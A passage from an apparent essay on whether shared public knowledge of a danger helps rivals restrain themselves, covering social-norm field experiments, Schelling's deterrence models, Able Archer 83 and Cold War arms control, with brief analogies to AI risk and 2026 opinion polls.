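Without the remark about neighbours, the women changed their estimates of local opinion, but those who had heard the encouraging figure were no more likely to attend. With the remark, the gap in attendance between the women who had heard the encouraging figure and those who had heard the discouraging one shifted by 3 percentage points in the expected direction. A shift this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Nearly all of the shift came from the women who had heard the discouraging figure. About 19 per cent of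 them attended if they did not know what their neighbours had heard, and about 16 per cent if they knew that their neighbours had heard the figure too. Knowing that others had heard the encouraging figure did not raise attendance, and the overall effect had disappeared at later meetings.

The experiment supports the idea that people care what others have heard, but it gives little reason to hope that a silent majority can be emboldened this way. Esenaliev and colleagues suggest that a discouraging figure has more effect once neighbours have heard it because women then expect public scorn for taking part. Similarly, a government could make restraint less likely by announcing how little its rival fears a technology.

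The result also makes it less clear why an earlier, better-known experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues worked. In that experiment, Saudi men became more supportive of women working after learning that other men approved. Esenaliev and colleagues point out that the men had answered the survey together in one room. Each could have inferred that the others were getting the same news, so the experiment may have changed more than second-order beliefs.

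### Knowing that others heard the message

A 2013 experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico, used the same message throughout but varied whether listeners could tell that others had heard it. The message was an hour-long audio soap opera, made with UNESCO's involvement, about a loving husband who becomes violent. The town's loudspeaker broadcast it, but hills blocked the sound from reaching some homes.

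Outside the loudspeaker's range, some randomly chosen households received the soap opera on a CD, and the people delivering it hinted that no other household had received one. Within range, some randomly chosen households received an invitation to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall, while the rest could hear the broadcast from home. Over the next few days, interviewers questioned 340 people.

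The CD had no detectable effect. Compared with people who received it, those invited to the cafeteria were

- 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group on violence against women;
- 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife;
- more likely to think that the community saw such violence as a serious problem.

These differences are large, especially since the comparison includes every invited household and only about a quarter came. The script also told listeners that the people of Quialana believed beating women was wrong, so the CD households heard a claim about their neighbours' opinions, but hearing it in private had no effect on them. Among those who could hear the broadcast at home, beliefs about the community also shifted, but the evidence that they would act differently was weaker.

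Hills rather than a lottery determined which homes the loudspeaker reached, so the two areas may have differed in unmeasured ways, although they looked alike on the available measures. People who went to the cafeteria could also talk afterwards, which may explain part of the effect. Those invited to the cafeteria were more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent, perhaps because the event also showed how common the violence was. An open discussion of a dangerous technology could likewise show rivals how far everyone has already gone with it.

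A larger experiment, in Benin, found no such advantage for public delivery. Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium*, gave villagers information about how well their representative had done in parliament before the 2015 election. In Benin, politicians often reward villages that vote for them, so a village that switches to judging candidates on their record may lose out if others don't switch. The researchers randomly varied whether villagers

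1. received the information privately or at a public screening;
2. also saw a message explaining why work in parliament mattered to them;
3. learned that many other villages in the area were getting the information, or that theirs was the only one.

Official election results showed no difference between private and public delivery. Villagers rewarded good performance and punished bad only when they had seen the explanation and knew that many other villages were getting the information too. When few villages heard about a good record, the politician lost votes as a result. Adida and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was coordination between villages rather than within them. Like rival governments, each village had to guess what distant groups would do. But knowing that others had been informed helped only when people also had reason to care about the information.

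*Does Raising Voter Expectations Improve Accountability?* (Gottlieb 2012) found a similar pattern in Mali. Courses in six villages of each chosen district taught people what local government could do for them, and participants learned how many villages were taking part. Six villages were a majority in some districts and a small minority in others. Interviewers later asked people how much a poor candidate would have to pay for their vote in an imaginary election. Among those willing to sell, the fuller version of the course raised the price by about $4.60 where most villages had taken part and had no clear effect elsewhere.

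This evidence is weaker than the Benin result. The votes were hypothetical, and small districts may differ from large ones in ways that Gottlieb could not rule out. Gottlieb also added the hypothesis after writing the analysis plan. All the courses were public, so the experiment compares wide with narrow publicity and cannot show what private information would have done.

### Silence and sudden disclosure

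People may also hide their views on purpose. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. People who do this make others less willing to speak, because dissenters who stay silent look like supporters.

Kuran showed that such silence can break suddenly. Suppose ten officials all privately fear a technology, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. The first needs nobody, the second and third each need two, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first official speaks, but nobody follows, because the second and third are each waiting for two people to speak. Now suppose the second official becomes slightly braver and needs only one. The second then speaks, followed by the third, the fourth, and so on until all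 ten have spoken.

The ten looked almost the same from outside just before the change as they had for years. Kuran used this argument to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part. The argument also implies that a single disclosure will usually achieve nothing, and that nobody can tell in advance which one will set off the rest.

A cascade of this kind does not require common knowledge, because the fourth official only has to count three speakers, whatever those three know about one another. A public event could lead all ten to speak at once, even without the second official's change of heart. If they learned together that every one of them was afraid, each could expect the other nine to join in. They might also all stay silent, as in an assurance game. Whether officials speak because of a cascade or a public event, speaking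 is much easier than giving up a technology, and ten officials who have admitted their fear may still disagree about whether to stop.

### What is known about AI

Americans' own worries about AI are well documented. AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

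These polls measure people's own beliefs, and there is little data on how they perceive the beliefs of others. No survey comparable to the climate studies seems to have asked citizens, AI researchers and officials in the United States and China what they think others believe about AI risk. AI may not show the same gap as climate change. Sparkman and colleagues suspect that the climate gap arose partly because American news media gave too much time to people who denied climate change, and coverage of AI may have had different effects. Researchers at AI companies who are afraid but speak cautiously would fit Kuran's description, though a poll of the general public cannot detect them.

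For rival powers, the most useful surveys would measure what each government thinks the other believes, but the climate surveys mostly ask people about their own compatriots. Their results could still matter indirectly, because a leader who underestimates voters' concern has less reason to seek an agreement. Sparkman and colleagues cite research finding that many congressional staff members underestimated local support for limits on carbon pollution.

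Governments, unlike villagers, have intelligence services. They can also question each other directly, but a rival's warning may be a trick. The Kyrgyz women had no such reason to distrust their neighbours, yet learning their neighbours' views in private did not change what they did. Two governments that secretly corrected their estimates of each other's fear might also keep acting as before, if each expected the other to act on its old estimate.

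## Nuclear deterrence and what each side must know about the other

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the rival knows about it, and some argue that each side must also know what the other knows. If Washington can retaliate but fears that Moscow doubts this, Washington may expect an attack and be tempted to strike first. Moscow then has to worry about that temptation, and so on. On this view, peace rests on common knowledge that any attack would be suicidal. The historian Miles comes close to this view in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, writing that policymakers around the world knew nuclear war would bring only disaster, and that this "common understanding was a crucial force for its prevention".

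### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. But each may shoot in self-defence, and two nuclear powers could reason in the same way:

1. A does not want war but thinks B might attack.
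2. B realises that A may think this, and fears that A will strike first to protect itself.
3. A realises that B has this fear, which gives A another reason to expect an attack.

Schelling asked whether such fears could build on each other if both sides were rational. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, being surprised is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. These payoffs make it an assurance game. Each side also has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through madness or accident, and both sides know both probabilities.

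If B means to wait, waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P* to A, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *P*), so A does better to wait as long as B's *P* is below 0.5. If both sides' probabilities are 0.2, neither has enough reason to attack, and each knows this about the other, so neither has to fear that the other will attack out of fear. If B's probability is 0.6, A attacks in self-defence, and B foresees this and attacks too. Common knowledge of the risks therefore stops this chain of fear when both risks are small, but makes war certain when one of them is large.

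Schelling found that fears build on each other when they change how each side treats a warning. A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A frightened government will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake, and this frightens its rival into acting on weaker evidence too. If each side's annual chance of a mistaken attack is 1 per cent plus half of its rival's chance, both settle at 2 per cent. With nine-tenths instead of half, both settle at 10 per cent, and if each side adds all of its rival's chance, the risk keeps rising without settling.

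Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019) reports that by October 1957 the United States was keeping up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. In April 1958, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how two bomber fleets, each launched by mistake, could meet over the Arctic and conclude that war had begun. Wilson traces Schelling's idea of stability to the Keynesian models of the economy in which he had trained, rather than to game theory. Deterrence seemed durable to Schelling because the system could absorb shocks even if leaders were not perfectly rational.

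### Weapons that survive the first blow

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Schelling compares nuclear rivals to two armed men in the Old West. Each has a reason to draw early if the first to shoot survives, but neither gains by drawing first if both are sure to live long enough to shoot back.

In his model, a side can tolerate a probability of attack of up to 1 − *h*, where *h* is both the value of a successful surprise attack and the loss from suffering one. With *h* at 0.5, A waits unless B is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If better protection of both sides' weapons lowers *h* to 0.1, A waits unless B is more than 90 per cent likely to attack. A needs to know that both arsenals would survive, but it hardly needs to know what B thinks A will do. Second-strike capability thus stops the chain of reasoning mainly by making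 each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs unimportant, and it works even if the two sides have only mutual knowledge of it.

Schelling himself asked for more than this. He wanted the United States to assure its enemy that "we know that he knows" America can retaliate. This third-order knowledge was meant to convince the Soviet Union that the United States would not lose faith in its own deterrent and strike first. By his formula, though, such assurance matters less as the weapons become safer.

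Larger arsenals can also be safer. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground, an attacker needs just over 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to fewer than 100, more than 800 to reduce a force of 400 to that level, and more than 2,400 for a force of 800. Schelling likewise thought that Americans should perhaps welcome Soviet missile submarines that nobody could find, because a rival whose weapons are safe has less reason to panic.

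### The secret doomsday machine

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told anyone. Strangelove points out that a secret deterrent cannot deter. The real Soviet Union later built a less extreme version, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", and its leadership did not tell the West about it. According to Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?* (2015), its sensors would detect whether a nuclear attack had taken place, and a few officers in a deep bunker could then launch long-range missiles even if the country's leaders were dead.

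Nautilus concludes that the Soviets missed the point of Perimeter by keeping it secret. They did give up whatever extra deterrence it could have provided, but this was probably not much, because the United States already expected retaliation from ordinary Soviet missiles and submarines. Even a secret system can calm its owner, because a leader who trusts it can wait to see whether a warning is false, knowing that killing him will not prevent retaliation. But the United States did not know about Perimeter, so it still had to fear a hasty Soviet launch.

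The film's lesson is about first-order knowledge. Suppose that A gains 5 from an attack if B does not retaliate and loses 100 if B does. A is deterred if it puts the chance of retaliation above about 5 per cent. This holds whether or not B knows what A believes, and even if A's belief is false, because a convincing bluff deters as well as a real weapon. Deterrence therefore does not strictly require common knowledge.

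### Whether a victim would retaliate

Retaliation cannot bring back a destroyed city, so an attacker might doubt that a rational victim would order it. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, Zagare (2018) argues that Schelling and other classical deterrence theorists never dealt with this problem consistently. They usually modelled deterrence as a game of chicken, in which war is the worst outcome for both sides. A victim would then do better to give in than to retaliate, so the attacker would gain by striking first. According to Schelling, nobody struck because each side feared the other would retaliate irrationally. Zagare objects that Schelling assumes leaders are rational when a threat deters them but irrational when they make one.

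In the game Zagare prefers, both sides choose at the same time whether to wait or attack, and if only one attacks, the other can retaliate. Each side ranks winning first, then peace, then war, and losing last. A side that is attacked will therefore retaliate, and because both sides know this, both can rationally wait. But both can also rationally attack if each expects the other to.

Zagare also describes a version in which neither side knows whether the other would rather retaliate or give in. This version has an equilibrium in which neither side attacks, whatever their actual preferences. In these models, common knowledge of the two sides' preferences is neither necessary nor sufficient for peace.

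Zagare makes retaliation rational by assuming that the victim prefers war to defeat, but nobody can check that preference beforehand. Schelling relied instead on what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". No government fully controls a crisis, and officials can misjudge events or react to false alarms. If a 5 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter, it matters little whether that chance comes from calculation, anger or loss of control.

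### When it matters what the rival thinks

Higher orders of knowledge become important in a crisis, when each government has to interpret the other's moves. A government may send its bombers into the air only to protect them from a surprise attack, but its rival could mistake the takeoff for the start of an attack. Before giving the order, the government has to guess what its rival will think it intends.

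Schelling asked how the United States could prove to the Soviet Union that it was not attacking. A verbal denial would not be enough, because an attacker would deny it too. He suggested building spare capacity into any inspection system, so that in an emergency each side could quickly show the other where its forces were. But he also saw that inspection could be dangerous, because it could expose a temporary weakness. High winds had once put a large part of America's B-36 bomber fleet out of action, and a rival with inspectors on the spot would have known exactly when that happened.

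The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux argues in *What the Enemy Knows* (*British Journal of Political Science*, 2020) that doubt about what a rival knows can cause war even when both states know the facts. War harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both should prefer. The standard explanation for why they fail to reach one is that one side has private information about its strength or resolve. A simple bargaining example shows how they can fail even when both know who is stronger.

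Two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. They used to be evenly matched, so fighting was worth 50 − 10 = 40 to A. B's army has since decayed, so A now has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and fighting is worth 80 − 10 = 70 to it. B knows this, and A has found out through spies, but B does not know that A knows. B can make one offer.

- If B offers 70, A accepts whether or not it knows of B's weakness, and B keeps 30.
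- If B offers 40, an uninformed A accepts, and B keeps 60. An informed A fights, and war is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to B.

If B thinks A is less than 60 per cent likely to know that B is weak, B does better on average by offering 40. A does know, so it refuses and they fight, even though both sides knew the true odds and an offer of 70 would have prevented the war. A could tell B that it knows, but B might think A is bluffing.

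If each side lost 50 in a war instead of 10, B would take the gamble only if it put the chance that A knew below about 23 per cent. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater, which should make governments even more reluctant to gamble this way.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought it might be cover for a real attack. The KGB had been looking for signs of a Western first strike since 1981, in an effort called Operation RYaN. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a private research organisation, show that in February 1983 the KGB told its agents to watch blood banks and civil defence shelters, and warned them that an attack might be disguised as military exercises.

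Much of the evidence that the danger was serious comes from a 1990 review by the US president's intelligence advisory board. According to the National Security Archive (2016), the board found that Soviet helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Warsaw Pact had also suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) added the newly declassified detail that crews had loaded real nuclear bombs onto several planes.

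The board said US intelligence analysts had made an "especially grave error". They knew that the United States would not start a war and assumed that Soviet leaders knew this too. President Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had also assumed the Russians considered an American first strike unthinkable, and that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet officials feared one.

Miles, who worked from Warsaw Pact archives and interviews with Soviet officers, thinks there was no near miss. NATO held similar exercises every year, and an East German report written beforehand said that the nuclear part did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. A spy inside NATO headquarters saw no sign that NATO was preparing for war. Soviet officers monitored NATO's circuits for releasing nuclear weapons and thought they would recognise a real order. The Warsaw Pact ended its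 alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, and the Politburo's next meeting dealt only with domestic matters. Miles also finds that Operation RYaN was still far from operational.

The two accounts are closer than they look. The National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, and Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness. The loaded bombs show that local commanders took precautions, but not that Moscow expected an attack. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) still called the scare a myth a month after Slate's report. Miles is probably right that war was not close, though the most important Soviet files remain closed and retired officials may prefer to remember themselves as calm.

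If Miles is right, a spy whom NATO did not know about helped the Soviets learn that NATO was only rehearsing. That secret knowledge was enough, even though the two sides had no common knowledge that the exercise was harmless.

### The luck objection

If avoiding nuclear war depended on luck, the fact that none occurred may be weak evidence of what rivals knew. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes two men who chose not to act in 1983. On 26 September, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a computer warning of incoming American missiles. During Able Archer, the American general Leonard Perroots saw that Soviet forces were on alert and did not raise the readiness of his own. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to let his submarine fire a nuclear torpedo when the two other senior officers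 wanted to. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, said that "plain dumb luck" had got the world through that crisis.

The record of avoiding nuclear war is too short to rule out luck. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent each year since, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 3 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 10 per cent.

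How far an officer like Petrov should trust an alarm depends on how likely he thinks an attack is, so his decision was not just luck. If false alarms occur on one day in a thousand, an officer who puts the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million should be almost certain that an alarm is false. If he puts that chance at one in a hundred, he should think the alarm about 91 per cent likely to be real. According to Miles, the Soviet General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement straight away, which suggests that its officers did not expect an attack either. Believing that a rival is unlikely to strike therefore gives some protection against faulty equipment. Arkhipov's case is harder to explain this way, because his colleagues thought the attack had already begun, and a different third officer might have agreed with them.

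### Non-use as a convention or a taboo

Deterrence cannot explain why governments have also refrained from using nuclear weapons against countries that have none. Schelling thought that this restraint rested on a convention. A small nuclear bomb need not do more damage than a large conventional attack, but people everywhere expect others to treat all nuclear weapons as different. Everyone can also recognise the line "no nuclear weapons", whereas rivals could keep arguing about a limit on bomb size. Each war that ends without a nuclear explosion strengthens the expectation, because everyone can see that none was used. In his preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling was thankful that nobody had yet broken the tradition.

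The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that the restraint is also moral. In her account, American leaders came to believe that a civilised country does not use nuclear weapons, and this belief helped keep them from doing so in Korea and Vietnam. Fear of a Soviet response may have played a part in both wars, but it cannot explain American restraint before 1949, when no other country had the bomb. Some strategists wanted to use that advantage, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union at once. Field (2014) reports in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered a first strike, but neither would approve an unprovoked one. He concludes that deterrence has worked only because people are not the purely self-interested calculators of game theory.

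These explanations differ in how much each side has to know. In Schelling's account, restraint is a convention that lasts only while each government expects the others to keep it. It therefore depends on beliefs about others' beliefs, which supports a role for something like common knowledge. Tannenwald's account suggests that some restraint would survive without common knowledge, because a leader who thinks using the bomb is wrong will hold back regardless of what others expect. Neither a convention nor a taboo against using nuclear weapons stopped the two superpowers from building tens of thousands of them, and it took negotiated treaties to limit those arsenals.

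## Nuclear arms control after the danger was acknowledged in public

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first important arms control agreements in 1963, and others followed in 1972 and 1987. The 1963 and 1987 agreements came after the two governments had openly recognised that a nuclear war would ruin both countries. Those two cases are the best historical support for the idea that open recognition helps rivals restrain themselves. But the leaders had usually known of the danger for years, and other things were changing at the same time.

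### After the Cuban missile crisis

Before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both understood what nuclear weapons could do, but neither could know how far fear would hold the other back. Khrushchev later said that he could not sleep for days after first learning the facts about nuclear weapons in 1953. After a briefing on nuclear war in 1961, Kennedy remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race."

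From 22 to 28 October the world watched the two governments approach war and then avoid it. During the crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they were like two people pulling on a knotted rope, who might tighten the knot until nobody could untie it. As the crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they should give priority to a ban on nuclear tests.

On 20 June 1963, less than eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. One of Khrushchev's letters during the crisis had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

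The best evidence that the crisis mattered is that the Soviet Union rejected nearly the same treaty when the United States and Britain proposed it in August 1962, but Khrushchev proposed one himself ten months later. By then Kennedy had promised, in a speech on 10 June 1963, not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and Soviet newspapers had printed the speech in full. A conditional promise suits an assurance game because it shows that the speaker prefers to hold back and fears only doing so alone.

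The superpowers had other reasons to sign the treaty in 1963. Both had carried out a record number of tests the year before, so they had less need to test again. Fallout had worried the public since the 1950s. Khrushchev's quarrel with China was becoming an open break, which gave him a reason to improve relations with the West. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, since both countries carried out more tests after it than before.

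### The 1972 agreements

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, without a comparable scare beforehand. By then each side could count the other's missile silos from space, and each knew that it could not escape retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was meant to keep both sides vulnerable to retaliation. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might strike first and rely on its defences to stop the few missiles its enemy had left. The treaty therefore limited each side to two missile defence sites. A separate interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

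In both texts, the two sides also promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification or deliberately hide weapons from them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the term covers classified ways of collecting data, such as remote sensing and intercepting signals from missile tests. In 1972 it mainly meant spy satellites, which both governments kept silent about for a long time.

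These promises made ambiguous sightings easier to deal with. A cover over a missile silo might keep off the rain or hide something, but a government could now object to the cover itself without having to prove what was underneath. When American crews put large shelters over silos during construction in the 1970s, Soviet officials complained in a joint commission for such disputes, and the United States later made the shelters smaller.

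Each side could now check whether the other was keeping the agreements, and knew the other could check too. Common knowledge of each other's conduct helps rivals in an assurance game more than another reminder of the danger does. But the agreements helped produce that common knowledge, so it can't explain why the two sides first agreed.

The 1972 limits also failed to cover warheads, the fastest-growing part of the race. They applied only to launchers, so both sides put several warheads on each missile. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the world total of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986.

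### Nuclear winter and *The Day After*

In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a model of how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2024), they concluded that soot from the fires could rise into the stratosphere and cool large parts of the Earth for months. They thought average temperatures could fall by 15 to 25°C even without a full-scale war (Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*).

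If they were right, an attacker would suffer terribly even if the victim never fired back. In Schelling's example of surprise attack, where peace is worth 1, waiting is the better choice as long as the rival is less than 50 per cent likely to attack. If any attack also brings a nuclear winter that lowers each side's payoff by 4, that threshold rises to 90 per cent. A government that believed in nuclear winter would therefore have a strong reason for restraint even if it did not know whether its rival believed in it too.

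The scientists still took care to involve both sides. Sagan organised two conferences in 1983, with an unprecedented televised exchange between American and Soviet researchers, according to KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022). Soviet reports seemed to confirm the American result, but CIA analysts judged in *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (December 1984) that the Soviet work came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. The two countries' agreement was therefore weaker evidence about the climate than it looked. It showed that Soviet scientists were willing to endorse the warning in public, although American officials could dismiss this as propaganda.

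Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, said after leaving office that knowledge of nuclear winter was "a great stimulus to us" (Salon, *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*, 2000). In a 1994 interview, which the historian Vladislav Zubok quotes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, he mentioned the nuclear winter research alongside a simpler point, that a thousandth of the arsenal was enough to destroy all life. Both remarks are recollections, and neither ties the research to a particular decision. The CIA admitted in the same 1984 report, which The Black Vault later posted, that it did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought about nuclear winter.

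An internal 1983 study at the US government's Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory found that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30°C (Portside, 2024). President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive (2022). In February 1985 he told *The New York Times* that if one volcano could cause a year without a summer, as had happened in the nineteenth century, a nuclear war could do far worse. In an award announcement, KAUST credits the scientists' agreement with helping to persuade both leaders, but an award announcement is weak evidence for such a strong claim. *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (Rubinson, 2014) supports a safer claim, that the theory influenced the American debate and resonated on both sides of the Iron Curtain.

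There is clearer evidence of the effect of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the broadcast. He wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". But he already had figures as bad as anything in the film. Papers for his first full briefing on war plans, in February 1982, included a prediction of up to 80 million American losses (History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*). He concluded from the film that America had to do everything it could both to deter a nuclear war and to prevent one.

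By 18 November Reagan was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planning to present it as an argument for his existing policy. In the same entry, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government ought to tell them nobody had any such intention. That remark had more to do with common knowledge than anything in the film did, because Reagan had recognized that the Soviets were afraid of him and wanted them to know their fear was unfounded.

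About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on 20 November. It was a public event within the United States, but not one the two countries shared, because Soviet television didn't show the film until 1987. Three days after the American broadcast, as new American missiles arrived in West Germany, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. Arms talks did not resume until March 1985.

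### From Geneva to the INF Treaty

By the time Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, each government had separately declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. Reagan had said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in a radio address in April 1982, before either the film or the paper on nuclear winter appeared. Zubok found that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had agreed on this since the 1970s. Soviet leaders had been saying so publicly since the early 1980s.

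Both sides held the same belief, but neither recognised that the other held it. Reagan's adviser on negotiating with the Soviets was surprised when Gorbachev signed the sentence, and took it for "a major reversal of Soviet policy". Soviet planners had listed the same sentence as the most they could hope to get from Reagan. Each side could dismiss the other's speeches as propaganda, but in a joint text both leaders committed themselves in front of the same audience.

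An American and a Soviet diplomat negotiated the statement through the night, until about six in the morning, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit. It contained a good deal more than one sentence. In the text, which the Reagan Library (1985) has published, the two leaders also

- promised not to seek military superiority;
- called for early progress towards cutting their nuclear arms by half;
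- called for an interim agreement on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF);
- undertook to agree on ways to verify compliance.

Two years later, on 8 December 1987, they signed the INF Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side had sent inspectors to the other's territory to check.

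A belief that both sides held privately became public, and a treaty followed, so common knowledge seems to have helped the rivals act together. But the statement did not create much trust. After Geneva, Gorbachev told a small circle that Reagan would make a good neighbour in the country but left "a dismal impression" as a political partner. The two met again in Reykjavik in October 1986 and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed when Reagan refused to give up testing parts of his planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in space. Gorbachev then told the Politburo that Reagan "appears to be a liar".

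Gorbachev learned some of what he knew about Reagan's intentions privately, from third parties. In July 1986 the French president, François Mitterrand, urged him not to treat American politics as fixed, and said Reagan had common sense. Former president Nixon told him that Reagan was no longer one of those in Washington who hoped to make the Soviet system collapse. Such conversations could change what one leader believed about the other without creating common knowledge between them.

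The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear reactor in April 1986 probably changed Soviet thinking more than any other event. According to Zubok, Gorbachev was still hesitating between the old nuclear doctrine and his wish to abolish the weapons when Chernobyl "forced his hand". The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Chernobyl was a very public event, but it seems to have mainly changed how Soviet leaders themselves saw the danger, rather than what they thought Americans knew.

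### Rival explanations

Cost is the most familiar alternative explanation. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned his colleagues that another round of the arms race would be beyond Soviet capabilities and that they would lose it. Zubok gives several reasons to doubt that cost was decisive. Soviet designers had calculated that they could counter SDI for about a tenth of what it would cost the Americans. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo not to touch defence spending. Serious pressure on the budget came only towards the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty. Cost also does little to explain why the United States, the richer side, signed.

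Political change inside the Soviet Union better explains the timing. The Politburo had believed for a decade or more that nobody could win a nuclear war, yet it had kept trying to match and if possible surpass the American arsenal. Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, wanted to reform the country and thought that a constant struggle for parity made reform impossible.

Gorbachev also had the power to overrule his generals. In May 1987 a German amateur pilot flew a small plane from Finland to Moscow and landed on Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defence minister and begin purging the high command. He had already agreed to give up the SS-23, a missile whose tested range of 450 kilometres was too short for the negotiations to cover. The final treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

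Gorbachev gave up more than the United States asked for, which a cautious player in an assurance game would not do. He also stopped nuclear tests from the summer of 1985 until February 1987, although the United States refused to join him. He was willing to hold back alone, so he did not need common knowledge of the danger to start.

Gorbachev still needed an American partner. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a historian of the period says the treaty depended on Reagan's ambition and the bureaucratic skill of his adviser Paul Nitze, as well as Gorbachev's hopes of reducing or abolishing nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues point out that officials often credit arms control agreements for cuts in nuclear weapons, but that by far the largest part of the reduction since 1986 came in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

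The limits of verification explain much of what the agreements covered. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that other countries could detect from a distance. To distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. Even months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the two sides could not agree on a number, so underground tests stayed legal. In 1986, during talks on conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections for the first time, and Gorbachev assured Reagan at Reykjavik that he would go as far on verification as necessary. This change, which made the INF Treaty possible, was more a political decision than a technical advance.

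Another explanation is that scientists taught both governments the same ideas. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that arms control began with a community of American experts, including Schelling, who persuaded their own government and then spread their ideas to the Soviet Union. On this view, the ABM Treaty became possible once both sides reasoned from the same theory of what makes deterrence stable. Matthew Evangelista, whom Zubok quotes, credits the transnational disarmament movement with the idea of the Soviet test moratorium, and especially with its continuation after the United States refused to join. Gorbachev's advisers included the scientists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who had long discussed disarmament with Western colleagues.

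These networks could work without common knowledge. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, who met with Soviet scientists in the early 1980s, recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) that his group hoped the Soviet scientists were influential but did not know. They learned only later that Velikhov and Sagdeev were advising Gorbachev. The scientists may also have made common knowledge easier to reach, because governments that have learned the same theory are more likely to draw the same conclusion from a shared event, as Lewis's account requires.

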